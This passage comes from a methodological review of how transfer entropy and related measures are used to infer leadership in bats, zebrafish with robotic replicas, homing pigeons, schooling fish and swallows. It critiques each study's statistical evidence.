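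Roy and colleagues tested each direction against its own baseline. A significant result in one direction and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two directions differ, since the results could fall just either side of the threshold. Comparing net transfer entropy with its value in the swapped pairs would have tested the difference directly. Pooling the data also makes it unclear whether the effect appeared in most of the ten pairs or came mainly from one or two.

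### The cross-mapping check

Roy and colleagues also checked their results with a second method, convergent cross mapping, which runs the prediction in the opposite direction. If X drives Y, Y's movements should carry traces of what X did, so an analyst should be able to reconstruct X's movements from Y's.

The method represents each moment of Y by a short run of its recent values. To estimate X at a given moment, it finds the other moments when Y's recent values were most similar and uses the values of X at those moments. The correlation between the estimates and X's real values is the cross-map skill. The analyst then repeats the calculation with more and more data. If the coupling is real, the skill should rise and level off (the "convergence" in the name), because a longer recording contains closer matches.

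For the pairs without obstacles, the skill was about 0.75 for rear-to-front influence and about 0.35 for front-to-rear influence, both above the swapped baseline. But the rear-to-front value was still rising at the end of the data, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the series was too short for it to converge. The result therefore agrees with the transfer entropy result but does not meet the check's own standard for coupling.

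The two methods' results agreed less well in the other groups. Across all 30 pairs, transfer entropy was significant in both directions and cross mapping in neither. Roy and colleagues treat these results as consistent because two-way exchange means there is no single leader. However, if each bat influenced the other, cross mapping should have been able to detect this influence in both directions. Its results were no higher than the baseline, which looks more like a failure to detect any coupling.

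### Adding echolocation calls

Recording the bats' calls should help show whether the front bat responds to the rear bat's calls. For *Transfer Entropy Analysis of Interactions between Bats Using Position and Echolocation Data*, Shaffer and Abaid (2020) set up four thermal cameras and eight microphones on a bridge in Bristol, Virginia, where about 10,000 gray bats leave a culvert at dusk. They tracked 20 pairs and assigned each call to the front or rear bat by its loudness and its pattern of frequencies. Ten pairs came from the first ten minutes of the bats' departure and ten from about 45 minutes later. They calculated transfer entropy for turning and for speed, with and without a second series that marked when each bat called.

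For turning, only the early pairs showed transfer, from rear to front. Including the calls strengthened this result, which Shaffer and Abaid took as a sign that the front bat listens to the bat behind and adjusts its turns. Including them lowered the values in most of the other turning comparisons. For speed, transfer ran in both directions in the early pairs and in all 20 pairs together. In the late pairs it ran only from rear to front, and the difference between the directions was small.

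The standard of evidence was low, which limits the study's value as a replication in a new colony of a different species. Shaffer and Abaid compared the real pairs with 250 partner-swapped data sets and counted a value as significant if it was more than one standard deviation above the mean of the swapped sets. If the swapped values follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent would pass this test. The analysis of turning without the calls included six comparisons, one in each direction for the early pairs, the late pairs and all pairs together. One of the six passed, about as many as expected by chance.

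The calls also do not show what the front bat heard. A playback experiment would be more direct, and Shaffer and Abaid describe a similar one. When researchers played artificial calls to Mexican free-tailed bats flying in a laboratory, the bats navigated worst when the sound came from behind. This shows that sound from behind can affect how a bat flies, but not that one bat guides another.

### Whether the rear bat leads

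Other observations of bats make it less likely that the rear bat always leads. When Daubenton's bats hunt low over water, one copies the heading that the other had up to half a second earlier, and the two may swap roles during a flight. When one chases another along the same path, the bat in front leads. In looser coordinated flight, the bat that responds is not always the one behind. The responding bat nearly always has the other within range of its own sonar, which suggests that it uses echoes and does not depend on overhearing the other's calls.

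Bats may behave differently when hunting over open water than when leaving a roost. Still, role-swapping would be a problem for the cave and culvert studies, which labelled each bat by which one entered the view first and then pooled the flights. If the bats swapped roles during a flight, the pooled value would mix periods when the front bat led with periods when the rear bat did. The clips are also short compared with the bats' reactions. The Shandong pairs without obstacles were in view together for about 0.7 seconds on average, so a response that took half a second could appear only in the last part of each clip.

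*Sensorimotor strategies for rapid leadership takeover in flying echolocating bats* (Pradhan, 2025) provides data on changes of leader. The dataset groups flights by whether the leader changed. It includes the bats' speed and rate of turning before and during the turn, when each bat began to turn, and the power, length and frequency of their calls while leading, following or flying alone. It contains measurements and analysis code but no reported findings, so it does not yet show what makes one bat take over or whether calls play a part.

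Transfer from rear to front could appear even when the front bat leads. If the rear bat copies the front bat's turns slightly late, its present curvature resembles the front bat's curvature a moment earlier. Combined with the front bat's present curvature, this shows whether the front bat's turn is tightening or easing, which helps predict its curvature at the next step. A longer history of the front bat would supply the same information, but both studies that found rear-to-front transfer used a history length of one, so the information would count as transfer from the rear bat. Swapping partners doesn't expose the mistake, because it also removes the copying. Both studies leave open whether this happened.

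The surroundings may also account for some of the similarity between partners. Aung and Abaid (2026), in *Gray bats heighten their response to social cues when navigating group flight*, filmed bats at the same creek in Virginia and found that they tended to follow a wall, staying an average of 1.2 metres from it when alone and 1.8 metres in groups. Kong, Fuller and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual Modalities Guiding Bat Flight in a Native Habitat*, measured how quickly one wild bat's heading matched another's near a pole. Most pairs that aligned quickly passed the pole on the same side, so part of the alignment could come from taking the same route.

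Aung and Abaid describe the earlier results as "suggesting" rear-to-front transfer. In their own simulation of the colony, each bat responds only to bats and obstacles ahead of it. Because the model assumes this, the simulation is not evidence that real bats ignore those behind them. But this choice shows that the research group that reported the rear-leader finding has not built later work on that finding.

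The rear bat may sometimes influence the one in front, plausibly through its calls, but the evidence does not show that it generally leads. The evidence for rear leadership comes from a few seconds of flight in one species and a result in another that could easily be due to chance, while bats observed for longer take turns leading. The researchers also could not check any of these results, because they did not know independently which bat was leading. Roy and colleagues recommend testing the methods on simulated animals, where the researcher decides in advance which animal influences which.

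## Testing the method on known leaders: simulated fish and robots

Surrogate data can show that a transfer entropy is larger than chance would produce, but not that it identifies the right leader. To learn how often the method identifies the wrong leader, or finds one where there is none, researchers have to test it on pairs in which they already know which animal leads, if either does. Field recordings such as those of the bats seldom provide such pairs. Maurizio Porfiri's group at New York University has created known leaders by simulating pairs of zebrafish and by showing live zebrafish a robot.

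### A simulated fish that ignores its partner

Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016), in *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*, started from films of 17 live pairs in a circular arena 90 cm across and fitted a model of swimming to each of the 34 fish. A model fish swims at constant speed. Its turning rate fluctuates slightly at random, jumps suddenly about once every two seconds, and otherwise drifts towards a target that depends on the other fish:

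target turning rate = (1 + cos θ) [ kᵥ v sin φ + kₚ d sin θ ]

Here φ is the difference between the two fish's headings, θ is the partner's direction relative to the fish's heading, d is the distance between them and v is the fish's speed. The term with kᵥ turns the fish until it swims parallel to its partner (alignment), and the term with kₚ turns it towards its partner (attraction). The factor in front equals 2 when the partner is straight ahead and 0 when it is directly behind.

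Butail and colleagues made one fish a leader by setting its kᵥ and kₚ to zero, so that it ignored its partner while the partner still responded to it. They simulated 100 of these leader–follower pairs for two minutes each, and 100 leaderless pairs in which both fish responded equally strongly. They took the sine of each fish's heading every 0.2 seconds, which gave 600 values per fish, and calculated net transfer entropy with a history length of one.

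They then classified a pair as leaderless if the magnitude of its net transfer entropy was below a threshold. Otherwise, they used the sign to identify the leader. They did the same with two alternative measures. One was the average delay that gave the best lagged correlation, much like the pigeon method. The other was event timing, which counts how often one fish turns suddenly within 20 milliseconds after the other does.

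At its best threshold, net transfer entropy classified 87.5 per cent of the 200 pairs correctly, compared with 72.5 per cent for lagged correlation and 53.5 per cent for event timing. Calling every pair leaderless would have scored 50 per cent. Event timing probably did poorly because the model's sudden turns are random and independent in each fish, and a follower adjusts its turning over roughly half a second. Two sudden turns within 20 milliseconds would therefore usually be a coincidence.

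The best threshold for net transfer entropy was 0.17 bits. When Butail and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 bits, accuracy fell to about 53 per cent, presumably because almost every leaderless pair then counted as having a leader. The common practice of inferring leadership from the sign alone has a similar problem, because two equally responsive fish will hardly ever have a net value of exactly zero, and so the sign will nearly always suggest a leader.

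### What the simulations left untested

Butail and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 200 simulations they used to report the accuracy. They also chose the bin width, 0.1, because it separated those two sets of pairs most clearly. The 87.5 per cent accuracy is therefore a best case, and they could easily have checked it by running the chosen settings on fresh simulations. Accuracy would probably have fallen only slightly, since they tuned only two numbers on 200 pairs. Transfer entropy had one more adjustable setting than its rivals, but this is unlikely to explain why it classified 30 more pairs correctly than lagged correlation did.

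The threshold itself will not carry over to other data. A bin width of 0.1 divides the sine of the heading into 20 bins, which makes 8,000 possible combinations of source, target and next state for only 600 samples. With so few samples, the transfer entropy estimates in both directions must have been far too high. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes much of this bias if it is similar in both directions, but the size of the difference still depends on the number of bins and the length of the recording.

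The simulated followers were also unusually responsive. Butail and colleagues gave them the highest alignment and attraction values found among the 34 live fish, 31.9 and 5.72, compared with averages of 12.56 and 1.29. The two maximums came from different fish, and the fish with the strongest alignment had a fitted attraction of zero.

None of the recorded fish behaved like the simulated leaders either. All 34 tended, to some degree, to align with their partners. In one pair, the fitted alignment values were 5.5 and 31.9, so both fish responded, but one responded much more strongly. Researchers studying real pairs would most often want to detect this kind of unequal mutual influence, but the accuracy test included no examples of it.

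A second set of simulations varied the follower's responsiveness while the leader still ignored the follower. Across 50 combinations of alignment and attraction, net transfer entropy rose with alignment (r = 0.56) but not significantly with attraction (r = 0.25, p = 0.079). Butail and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured heading, which alignment affects directly. A fish that follows mainly by swimming towards its leader could look less influenced than it is. Similarly, the ant follower's control over pauses disappeared when the tracks were coded as turns. Even alignment accounted for only about 31 per cent of the variation in net transfer entropy, so it would be risky to conclude from a higher value that one pair has a stronger leader than another.

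The simulations also left out some of the main reasons the method might fail on live animals. The model has no walls, and before fitting it the researchers discarded the two-thirds of the filmed data in which a fish was close to the wall or its speed was far from average. Leaders never changed during a run, and nothing outside the pair affected both fish. The result therefore does not show whether transfer entropy can distinguish one fish following another from two fish reacting to the same surroundings.

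### A replica on a preset path

A robotic replica lets researchers keep one real fish in the test. If the experimenter sets the replica's path before the trial, the fish cannot change it, so influence can run only from replica to fish. This intervention also rules out a common cause that steers both, since a noise in the room may startle the fish but cannot move the replica off its path. Researchers can do the same with people by pairing them with a programmed partner.

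Butail, Ladu and colleagues (2014), in *Information Flow in Animal-Robot Interactions*, placed single zebrafish in the central compartment of a tank. A robotic arm moved a painted, life-sized replica in a repeated figure of eight behind a transparent panel at one end. After ten minutes of habituation, they filmed each fish for five minutes and recorded the fish's and replica's positions across the tank every two seconds, using seven bins.

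In ten trials, transfer entropy from the replica to the fish was significantly higher than from the fish to the replica (p = 0.007). When the researchers shifted the replica's path in time by a random amount, transfer entropy to the fish fell significantly, to an average of 0.25 bits. In nine trials with a live fish in place of the replica, transfer entropy did not differ significantly between the two directions (p = 0.193). The researchers expected this because each fish could see and respond to the other.

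The values from fish to replica are just as informative because the replica was a machine on a fixed path, so the fish had no influence on it. *Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy*, a review by Porfiri (2018), presents one trial in which transfer entropy was 0.638 bits from replica to fish and 0.357 bits from fish to replica. A researcher who didn't know about the fixed path could easily have concluded from the second value that the fish was influencing the replica. Butail, Ladu and colleagues call the reverse flow "misleading, but not unexpected".

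Bias probably explains part of it. Five minutes at two-second intervals gives 150 samples for 343 possible combinations of states, and Porfiri concedes that the series may have been too short. He also points to the replica's repetitive path. The replica crossed the middle of the tank in both directions, so with a history length of one, a fish trailing behind it could seem to lead it, just as a rear bat could. Using a longer history of the replica should reduce this error.

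The method also identified the wrong leader under some settings. The researchers repeated the analysis of one trial at sampling intervals from 0.06 to 5 seconds. At most intervals above half a second, the analysis identified the replica as the leader, but below half a second it identified the fish, even though the replica could not respond to it. They suggest that errors in tracking the fish happened to correlate with the replica's faster movements. In a study of two live animals, nobody would have known that the short intervals gave the wrong answer. Porfiri recommends repeating every analysis with different bins and intervals, and he would question a significant result that appears at only a few settings.

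### When a preset replica shows no influence

A fish cannot influence a replica that follows a preset path, but the replica may not influence the fish either, so negative results are hard to interpret. Porfiri reviews an experiment in which fish given one of four doses of caffeine, including zero, saw a small shoal of replicas. Net transfer entropy from replicas to fish was significant in only two of the four groups. In another experiment, replicas 2 and 3 cm long had a significant net influence on the fish, while those 4 and 6 cm long did not. Where the effect was not significant, the fish may have ignored the replicas, or the analysis may have missed their response. Without a separate measure of whether the fish responded, such experiments cannot show how often transfer entropy misses real influence.

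A moving replica may also affect fish in ways that don't depend on their seeing it. Porfiri describes a further experiment in which the researchers replaced the visible replica with a transparent one. The net direction was no longer significant, but transfer entropy to the fish remained higher than in a control condition. Porfiri thinks the fish were probably reacting to moving water and to the sound of the replica bumping against the partitions. The experiment could still show that the apparatus affected the fish, but not that they were following something they took for another fish.

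Robotic predators provide a similar test of a different response. A preprogrammed replica of a red tiger oscar, a fish that preys on other fish, had a significant net influence on zebrafish, whereas a moving rod without the replica did not. In *Zebrafish Adjust Their Behavior in Response to an Interactive Robotic Predator*, Spinello, Yang and colleagues (2019) went on to build a version that could react to the zebrafish's position. Researchers can also use a robot to change how other animals affect each other. In *Ecology of fear in highly invasive fish revealed by robots*, mosquitofish and tadpoles influenced each other's use of space, but when a robotic predator was present, the influence ran only from the mosquitofish to the tadpoles.

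A preset leader can also be too regular for transfer entropy to detect. Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, put a robot among five zebrafish in a ring-shaped corridor and, in one condition, had it swim clockwise throughout. The shoal went clockwise about 65 per cent of the time, which suggests that the robot had some effect. But they coded behaviour as clockwise or counterclockwise, so the robot's coded direction never changed, like that of the walker that always goes left, and transfer entropy could not detect its influence. Papaspyros and colleagues warn that the measure cannot safely support causal conclusions.

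### A replica that follows the fish

If experimenters program a replica to copy a fish, the fish is certain to influence the replica. Kim, Ruberto and colleagues (2018) reversed the known direction of influence this way in *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus*. Two cameras tracked a zebrafish in the central compartment, and every half second a computer sent a new position to a replica in a side compartment. The replica could follow the fish on some axes and a preset path on the others. The preset paths came from recordings of live fish, so they were less repetitive than a figure of eight.

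Kim and colleagues ran ten trials in each of six conditions and calculated transfer entropy separately for position across the tank and for depth. The p-values below are for net transfer entropy.

| Condition | Net direction across the tank | Net direction in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Replica preset on all axes | Replica to fish (p = 0.012) | Replica to fish (p = 0.010) |
| Replica follows towards and away from the fish | Replica to fish (p = 0.046) | Not significant (p = 0.070) |
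| Replica follows across the tank | Fish to replica (p < 0.001) | Replica to fish (p < 0.001) |
| Replica follows in depth | Replica to fish (p = 0.006) | Fish to replica (p = 0.001) |
| Replica follows on all axes | Fish to replica (p < 0.001) | Fish to replica (p = 0.004) |
| Two live fish | Side fish to central fish (p = 0.024) | Side fish to central fish (p = 0.033) |

With the replica, nine of the ten comparisons gave the expected direction and the tenth was not significant. The strongest evidence comes from the two conditions in which the replica followed the fish on only one axis, either across the tank or in depth. The same fish and replica gave opposite directions on the two axes, as programmed, so a general difference between live fish and machines cannot explain the result. A camera that recorded only one axis would have missed the influence in the other direction.

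Transfer entropy from replica to fish also rose when the replica followed the fish across the tank. Kim and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback, in which a more responsive replica influences the fish more. They may be right, but the replica copied the fish after a delay and the analysis again used a history length of one, so some of the rise could be the same false reverse transfer.

### The unexpected leader in pairs of live fish

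The results for live pairs are harder to explain. Kim and colleagues called the fish in the narrow side compartment the "stimulus" fish and the one in the larger central compartment the "focal" fish. These labels described where the fish were placed, and neither was known to be a leader. Yet the stimulus fish had the greater influence on both axes. The 2014 experiment had a similar design but found no significant direction between live fish, which had counted in the method's favour.

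The evidence for this asymmetry is fairly weak. Kim and colleagues used one-sided tests, which suit the replica conditions because they could expect a direction from the programming. For two live fish, either of which might lead, a two-sided test is more appropriate and would double the p-values to 0.048 and 0.066.

If the asymmetry is real, the side fish may have had more influence, perhaps because it could not swim far from the partition and so stayed in view. The robot's rod could also have produced the asymmetry. The experimenters moved it, with no replica attached, in the side fish's compartment to keep noise and background the same in all conditions. Both fish could have reacted to the rod, and if the side fish reacted sooner because it was nearer, its movements would have predicted the other's without influencing them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

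The two studies also gave opposite results when comparing live fish with replicas. In 2014, transfer entropy to the central fish was higher from the replica than from a live fish, but in 2018 it was lower from a preset replica than from a live fish. The studies used different paths, bins and recording times, any of which can change transfer entropy, so neither comparison is good evidence that fish respond more to one than to the other.

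### Relaying behaviour between two tanks

Karakaya, Macrì and Porfiri (2020), in *Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots*, used robots to connect two live fish. They tested 12 pairs, each with one large and one small fish of the same sex, under three conditions. In the first, the two fish swam together. In the second, they swam in separate tanks, each with a replica that matched the other fish's size and copied its movements in real time. In the third, the experimenters swapped the replicas, so that each fish swam with a replica of its own size that moved like the other fish.

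They coded behaviour by whether speed and turning rate were each rising or falling. When the fish shared a tank, transfer entropy from the small fish to the large fish was about 10 per cent higher than the reverse, a small but significant difference (p = 0.009). With matching replicas it was about 28 per cent higher (p < 0.001), and with swapped replicas there was no significant difference (p = 0.129). Lagged correlation of speed showed the same pattern, with the small fish ahead by less than a tenth of a second on average in the first two conditions and no significant leader in the third.

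Because the fish were in separate tanks, they could not react to the same ripple or to each other's smell, which can confound studies of animals moving together. The robots were the main way one fish could affect the other. Changing only the replicas' size appears to have changed the balance of influence, although Karakaya and colleagues did not report directly testing the difference between the matched and swapped conditions.

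However, nobody knew beforehand that the small fish led. Agreement between methods and conditions makes the finding more credible, but it does not measure accuracy, because both methods could have the same error. The experimenters could have created a known leader with this equipment by relaying the small fish's behaviour to the large one while showing the small fish a replica on a preset path.

### How far the validation reaches

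The simulations and robot experiments support a fairly narrow use of the method. Net transfer entropy usually identifies the leader correctly when one animal ignores the other or a machine copies an animal, provided the analyst records the behaviour that carries the influence and samples it at a suitable rate. The evidence is much weaker for using it to decide which of two animals has more influence when each responds to the other.

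The robot experiments also tested averages across trials. A significant result over ten trials shows that the replica tended to influence the fish, but not in how many of those trials the method identified the leader correctly. Only the simulations measured accuracy pair by pair, and the method was wrong for one pair in eight even with strong coupling and settings tuned to the data. Researchers have since tried the method on larger simulated groups, where influence can also pass through a third animal.

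None of these figures can be applied directly to another species. The simulated zebrafish swam for two minutes per pair, far longer than the bats were in view. To learn how often the method would identify the right bat, researchers would need to simulate flights as short as the real ones, with the same walls, camera rate and history length. The simulations would need to include pairs in which the front bat leads, the rear bat leads, or each responds to the other.

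## Tracking leaders that change: pigeons and schooling fish

The simulated leaders and preset replicas kept the same role throughout, but real animals often don't. Hunting bats, for example, may swap roles within a single flight. The review *Entropy and Fractal Techniques for Monitoring Fish Behaviour and Welfare* warns that many transfer entropy studies assume a constant leader.

If the leader changes, a single value for the whole recording can hide both leaders. Suppose the two walkers from the earlier example swap roles halfway through a long walk. In each half, transfer entropy is 0.42 bits from leader to follower and zero in the other direction. An analyst who treats the walk as one recording gets 0.11 bits in both directions, so the net transfer entropy is zero. The walkers look equal and only weakly connected, although throughout the walk one of them was copying the other nine times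 in ten. The 0.11 bits is less than half of 0.42 because the calculation mixes the two halves' rules of behaviour, and the mixture predicts each half worse than the correct rule would.

### One value for each moment

Local transfer entropy, the logarithm inside the transfer entropy formula, can reveal such changes because it has a separate value for each step:

t(X→Y) = log₂ [ p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ, xₙ) / p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ) ]

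Both are probabilities of what the target actually did next. The upper one is based on the states of both the source and the target, and the lower one on the target's state alone. The local value is positive if knowing the source's state made the actual behaviour look more likely, and negative if it made it look less likely.

For the original walkers, whose leader never changes, there are four possibilities:

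| What the follower does | Share of steps | Local transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its direction, copying the leader | 66.6% | 0.38 |
| Changes direction, copying the leader | 23.4% | 1.55 |
| Changes direction, against the leader | 7.4% | −1.62 |
| Keeps its direction, against the leader | 2.6% | −2.79 |

The weighted average is 0.42 bits, as before. The leader is most informative when the follower changes direction to match it, because the follower's own past suggested that it would keep going the same way. On the one step in ten when the follower fails to copy, an observer who relied on the leader would predict the follower's move less accurately than one who ignored it. The local value is then negative, and researchers call the source misinformative. A negative local value is not an estimation error, unlike the slightly negative averages that the KSG estimator sometimes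 gives, and it does not mean that the source pushed the target the other way.

*Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) presented the measure and applied it to cellular automata, where it showed moving patterns that the average could not. In an example from *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), one cell's neighbour was still part of the regular background pattern. Knowing the neighbour's state lowered the probability of the cell's actual next state from 0.25 to 0.13, a local value of about −0.9 bits. In the same paper, an automaton whose local values formed no coherent pattern had a higher average transfer entropy than another automaton, 0.19 bits against 0.07.

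A drop in the local values also shows when the walkers exchanged roles, even if the analyst estimates the probabilities from the whole walk. With those estimates, the local values from the first walker to the second average 0.31 bits while the first walker leads and −0.09 bits after the exchange. The correct averages are 0.42 and zero.

### Pigeon pairs with a new partner each generation

Valentini and colleagues used both average and local values in their pigeon study, which reanalysed an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro. In each of the experiment's ten transmission chains, a pigeon flew home alone 12 times from the same site and then 12 times with a naïve partner. A new naïve bird then replaced the more experienced one, and the new pair made 12 flights. This replacement was repeated until the chain had five generations, counting the solo flights as the first.

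The chains ended up with better routes than birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. Their efficiency, the straight-line distance home divided by the distance flown, was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for solo birds and 0.85 for fixed pairs. If each naïve bird had simply followed its partner, transfer entropy should have run only from the experienced bird to the naïve one.

Valentini and colleagues coded each bird's turns as clockwise or counterclockwise, as they had for the insects, and analysed 343 paired flights averaging 8.65 minutes. In every generation, transfer entropy between the birds was significantly higher than in surrogate pairs made by swapping partners, and the naïve bird influenced the experienced one too. The naïve bird's turns reduced the remaining uncertainty about its partner's turns by 18.7–21.4 per cent, and the experienced bird's did so by 17.7–20.5 per cent.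 The naïve bird was the better predictor in the first two generations of pairs, the two were about equal in the next, and the experienced bird was the better predictor in the last.

The percentages are probably too high, because a flight of average length gives only about 2,600 samples to cover 1,024 possible combinations of ten past turns. If a bird used all the combinations equally often, the expected bias would be about 0.28 bits, and a turn with two possible values carries at most 1 bit. The real bias is probably smaller, because smooth flight uses some combinations far more than others. The surrogates have a similar bias, so the evidence that the birds influenced each other still holds. But the bias depends on how many different combinations occur in the target bird's past turns, so a gap of one percentage point could easily come from one bird flying less regularly than the other.

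The local values give clearer evidence of alternating roles. Valentini and colleagues grouped them by how far one bird was ahead of the other, and found that the bird in front was consistently more informative at distances of up to 30 metres. This fits the flock hierarchies found by Nagy and colleagues, in which leaders tended to fly near the front. Both birds repeatedly flew in front, and in all but one generation they spent about equal time there. The lengths of time each bird stayed in front suggest that the two may have changed places at random rather than at fixed intervals.

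The researchers then used front position to measure which bird was leading at each moment. They counted a pair as exploring when it was at least 300 metres from the route of its previous flight. The naïve and experienced birds led about equally, both when exploring and when keeping to the familiar route. On a new pair's first flight, however, the naïve bird started 31 of the 44 departures from the familiar route. These results depend on front position being a good guide to leadership at every moment, but the local values showed this only on average. The birds' order was also uncertain when they were almost level, because the GPS loggers had a median error of 1.69 metres in relative position.

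### Why knowing the route can lower the score

A bird that knows the way may fly steadily, and steady behaviour gives little new information. Suppose the leading walker changes direction on one step in twenty instead of one in five, while the follower copies it just as faithfully. Transfer entropy falls from 0.42 bits to 0.28, although the leader's influence has not changed. The follower now also moves steadily, so its own past predicts much of what it does. Dividing by the remaining uncertainty, as Valentini and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In this example, the share of uncertainty that the leader removes still falls from 47 to 37 per cent.

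By contrast, a naïve bird that veers off the route makes turns that its partner's past movements don't predict. If the partner follows, even briefly, each of those turns adds to the naïve bird's score. An experienced bird can bring the pair back by no longer following. This may decide the route home, but it gives the other bird few turns to copy. Transfer entropy at intervals of 0.2 seconds measures how the birds respond to each other's small turns, and it cannot show whose route they took.

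Freeman, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Group decisions and individual differences*, measured which bird's route each pair took. Their pigeons had already made 20 solo flights from the release site, and most had settled on different routes. The leader was the bird whose own route the pair stayed closer to. In 26 of 35 pairs, this was the bird that had repeated its solo route more exactly at its most consistent points. Predictable birds tended to lead by this measure, whereas transfer entropy can give a predictable bird a low score.

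Valentini and colleagues propose a different explanation for why the experienced bird was more informative in the last generation. By then the route had little room for improvement, so the experienced bird may have suppressed its partner's unhelpful departures from it. Their calculation can't test this, because it doesn't measure whether a turn made the route better or worse.

*Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* reanalysed the same chains without transfer entropy and simulated seven ways two birds might combine their solo routes. Only simple averaging matched both the efficiency of the real flights and the experienced bird's share of time in front, which was almost exactly half. This makes a permanent leader less likely, although the study again used front position as a proxy for influence, and the comparison used only seven to ten flights in each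 generation.

### Experience and rank in pigeon flocks

Experience had a clearer effect in larger flocks, but only at the top of the leadership hierarchy. Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, formed two flocks of ten pigeons, though one flock soon lost a bird. About half of each flock had made eight training flights from one site, and the rest had trained at another. Each flock then flew eight times from each site, so each bird was experienced at one site and inexperienced at the other. The researchers ranked the birds by the delay in lagged correlation, as Nagy and colleagues had done, rather than by transfer entropy.

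Experience did not determine rank throughout the hierarchy. The experienced birds did not fill the top half, the two halves did not change places at the other site, and experience had no significant effect on a bird's average delay (p = 0.110). However, an experienced bird held the top rank in 23 of the 32 flights (p = 0.020), including the first two flights of every series.

That last result is less secure than the p-value suggests, because the test treated each flight as independent. In one series of eight flights, experienced birds led six, and it was the same bird each time. Watts and colleagues left out this series and took the result as support for their conclusion, because experienced birds still led 17 of the remaining 24 flights (71 per cent). But the same test on those 24 flights would give a p-value of about 0.06.

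On their first flights together, the top-ranked bird in a mixed flock was experienced, whereas in Valentini and colleagues' pairs the naïve bird usually started departures from the familiar route. These results are compatible because a bird can start most of the detours and still turn later than its partner for most of the flight. Flock size may also matter. Watts and colleagues' ranks are averages over whole flights, so they would not show birds taking turns leading within a flight.

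### Information and misinformation during a U-turn

Fish in a school can change direction within a second or two, so it is easier to see which one turned first. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* examined groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where they could swim only clockwise or anticlockwise. The fish made 455 collective U-turns in ten one-hour trials without being deliberately disturbed.

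The researchers used the difference between two fish's headings to predict how one of them, the target, would change its heading. The best lag was 0.12 seconds, which they thought might reflect a fish's reaction time. They calculated local transfer entropy every 0.02 seconds for each of the 20 ordered pairs of fish. The values were small while the school swam steadily and largest near the middle of a U-turn.

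Their sign depended on the order in which the fish turned:

| Fish | Local values when the others predict this fish | Local values when this fish predicts the others |
|---|---|---|
| First to turn | Negative | Positive |
| Second to fourth | From more negative to more positive, in turning order | Negative before it turns, positive afterwards |
| Last to turn | Positive | Negative |

Fish in a school usually swim in the same direction, so if a neighbour has already turned, an observer will expect the target fish to turn too. If it does, the neighbour was informative. If the target turns while the neighbour is still swimming the old way, the neighbour was misinformative, because an observer would have expected the target to carry on.

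The researchers also mapped where the fish were at these moments. Positive values were strongest when the target was behind the source and its heading was closer to perpendicular than parallel to the source's. Negative values were strongest when the target was beside the source and facing the opposite way.

### Whether turning first amounts to leading

A fish can turn before the others without leading them. *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information* compares this to a race, where one runner is always in front but the others are running for the finish line, not following that runner. Similarly, if a noise startled five fish and each turned after a different delay, the early turns would still predict the later ones.

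Curtains surrounded the tank, the lighting was even, and the fish were isolated from vibrations, so a common cause is less likely. But the researchers compared the fish only two at a time, so the results do not show whether the last fish to turn responded to the first or to one that turned in between.

Local transfer entropy can be negative even when one fish influences another. A fish that keeps swimming in the old direction may make its neighbour turn later or less sharply, but the local value is still negative when the neighbour finally turns.

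Another limitation is that the researchers identified the U-turns from moments when the whole school reversed direction. The 455 events therefore probably exclude cases where one fish turned but rejoined the others when none followed. To learn how much influence the first fish has, a researcher would need to know how often the school ignores a fish that turns.

The analysis was not designed to test whether any particular fish led repeatedly. The researchers pooled data from all the fish and all ten trials, assuming that every fish responds in the same way. They averaged the results by turning order, so "the first fish" could be a different individual each time. Pooling gave them far more data, with about 1.85 million positions per fish track, but it removed any lasting difference in influence between individuals.

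They also used a Gaussian estimator, which assumes that the variables are jointly normal. The local value in bits is then

t = ½ log₂(σ₁² / σ₂²) + (r₁² / σ₁² − r₂² / σ₂²) / (2 ln 2)

Here r₁ is the prediction error at that moment without the source, r₂ is the error with it, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the corresponding error variances over all the data. During steady swimming both errors are small, so the value stays close to the first term, which is the average transfer entropy. U-turns are rare and sharp, and the model predicts them badly with or without the source. Because the errors are squared, a slight improvement or worsening in these predictions produces a large positive or negative value. The heights of the peaks therefore depend heavily on the normal assumption, which may fit such abrupt turns poorly. The signs are probably more reliable, especially since they follow the same order when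 averaged over 455 U-turns.

The researchers tested the local values against about 371 million surrogate values and corrected for the number of tests. But they made the surrogates by shuffling the source's values, so some local values may have counted as significant only because the fish's headings change gradually.

### Cutting the recording into windows

Another way to look for a change of leader is to divide the recording into short windows and calculate transfer entropy separately in each. *Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems* describes one such method. In each window, the researchers add up an animal's transfer entropy to the others and subtract the others' transfer entropy to it. They keep a running total of this difference across windows. The total rises while the animal leads and falls while it follows, so a peak marks a change from leader to follower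 and a trough marks the reverse.

The researchers first tested this on 30 simulated pairs of moving particles in which the leader changed after 10,000 steps. Using windows of 1,000 steps, the method detected the change in every pair and placed it at 10,200 steps on average. In earlier trials, windows outside the range of 800 to 1,000 steps had lower success rates and gave more variable estimates of when the change occurred. The method also needed a moderate amount of random movement. It could not distinguish leader from follower when there was too much, and without any, the particles settled into identical motion, so neither particle's movement gave new information about the other's.

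They then analysed 39 flights in which one cliff swallow chased another near a nesting colony. Over whole flights, transfer entropy identified the front bird as leader in 22 cases and the rear bird in two, and the result was unclear in 15. When the researchers analysed each flight in time windows, they found a possible change of leader in 16 flights. They suggest that the rear bird may sometimes herd the front one instead of following it.

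There was far too little data for the method. The flights lasted between 0.72 and 4.71 seconds, and each window covered 0.25 seconds, or 25 frames. Dividing acceleration into ten bins gave 1,000 possible combinations of source, target and next state, so almost any result from 25 observations could arise by chance.

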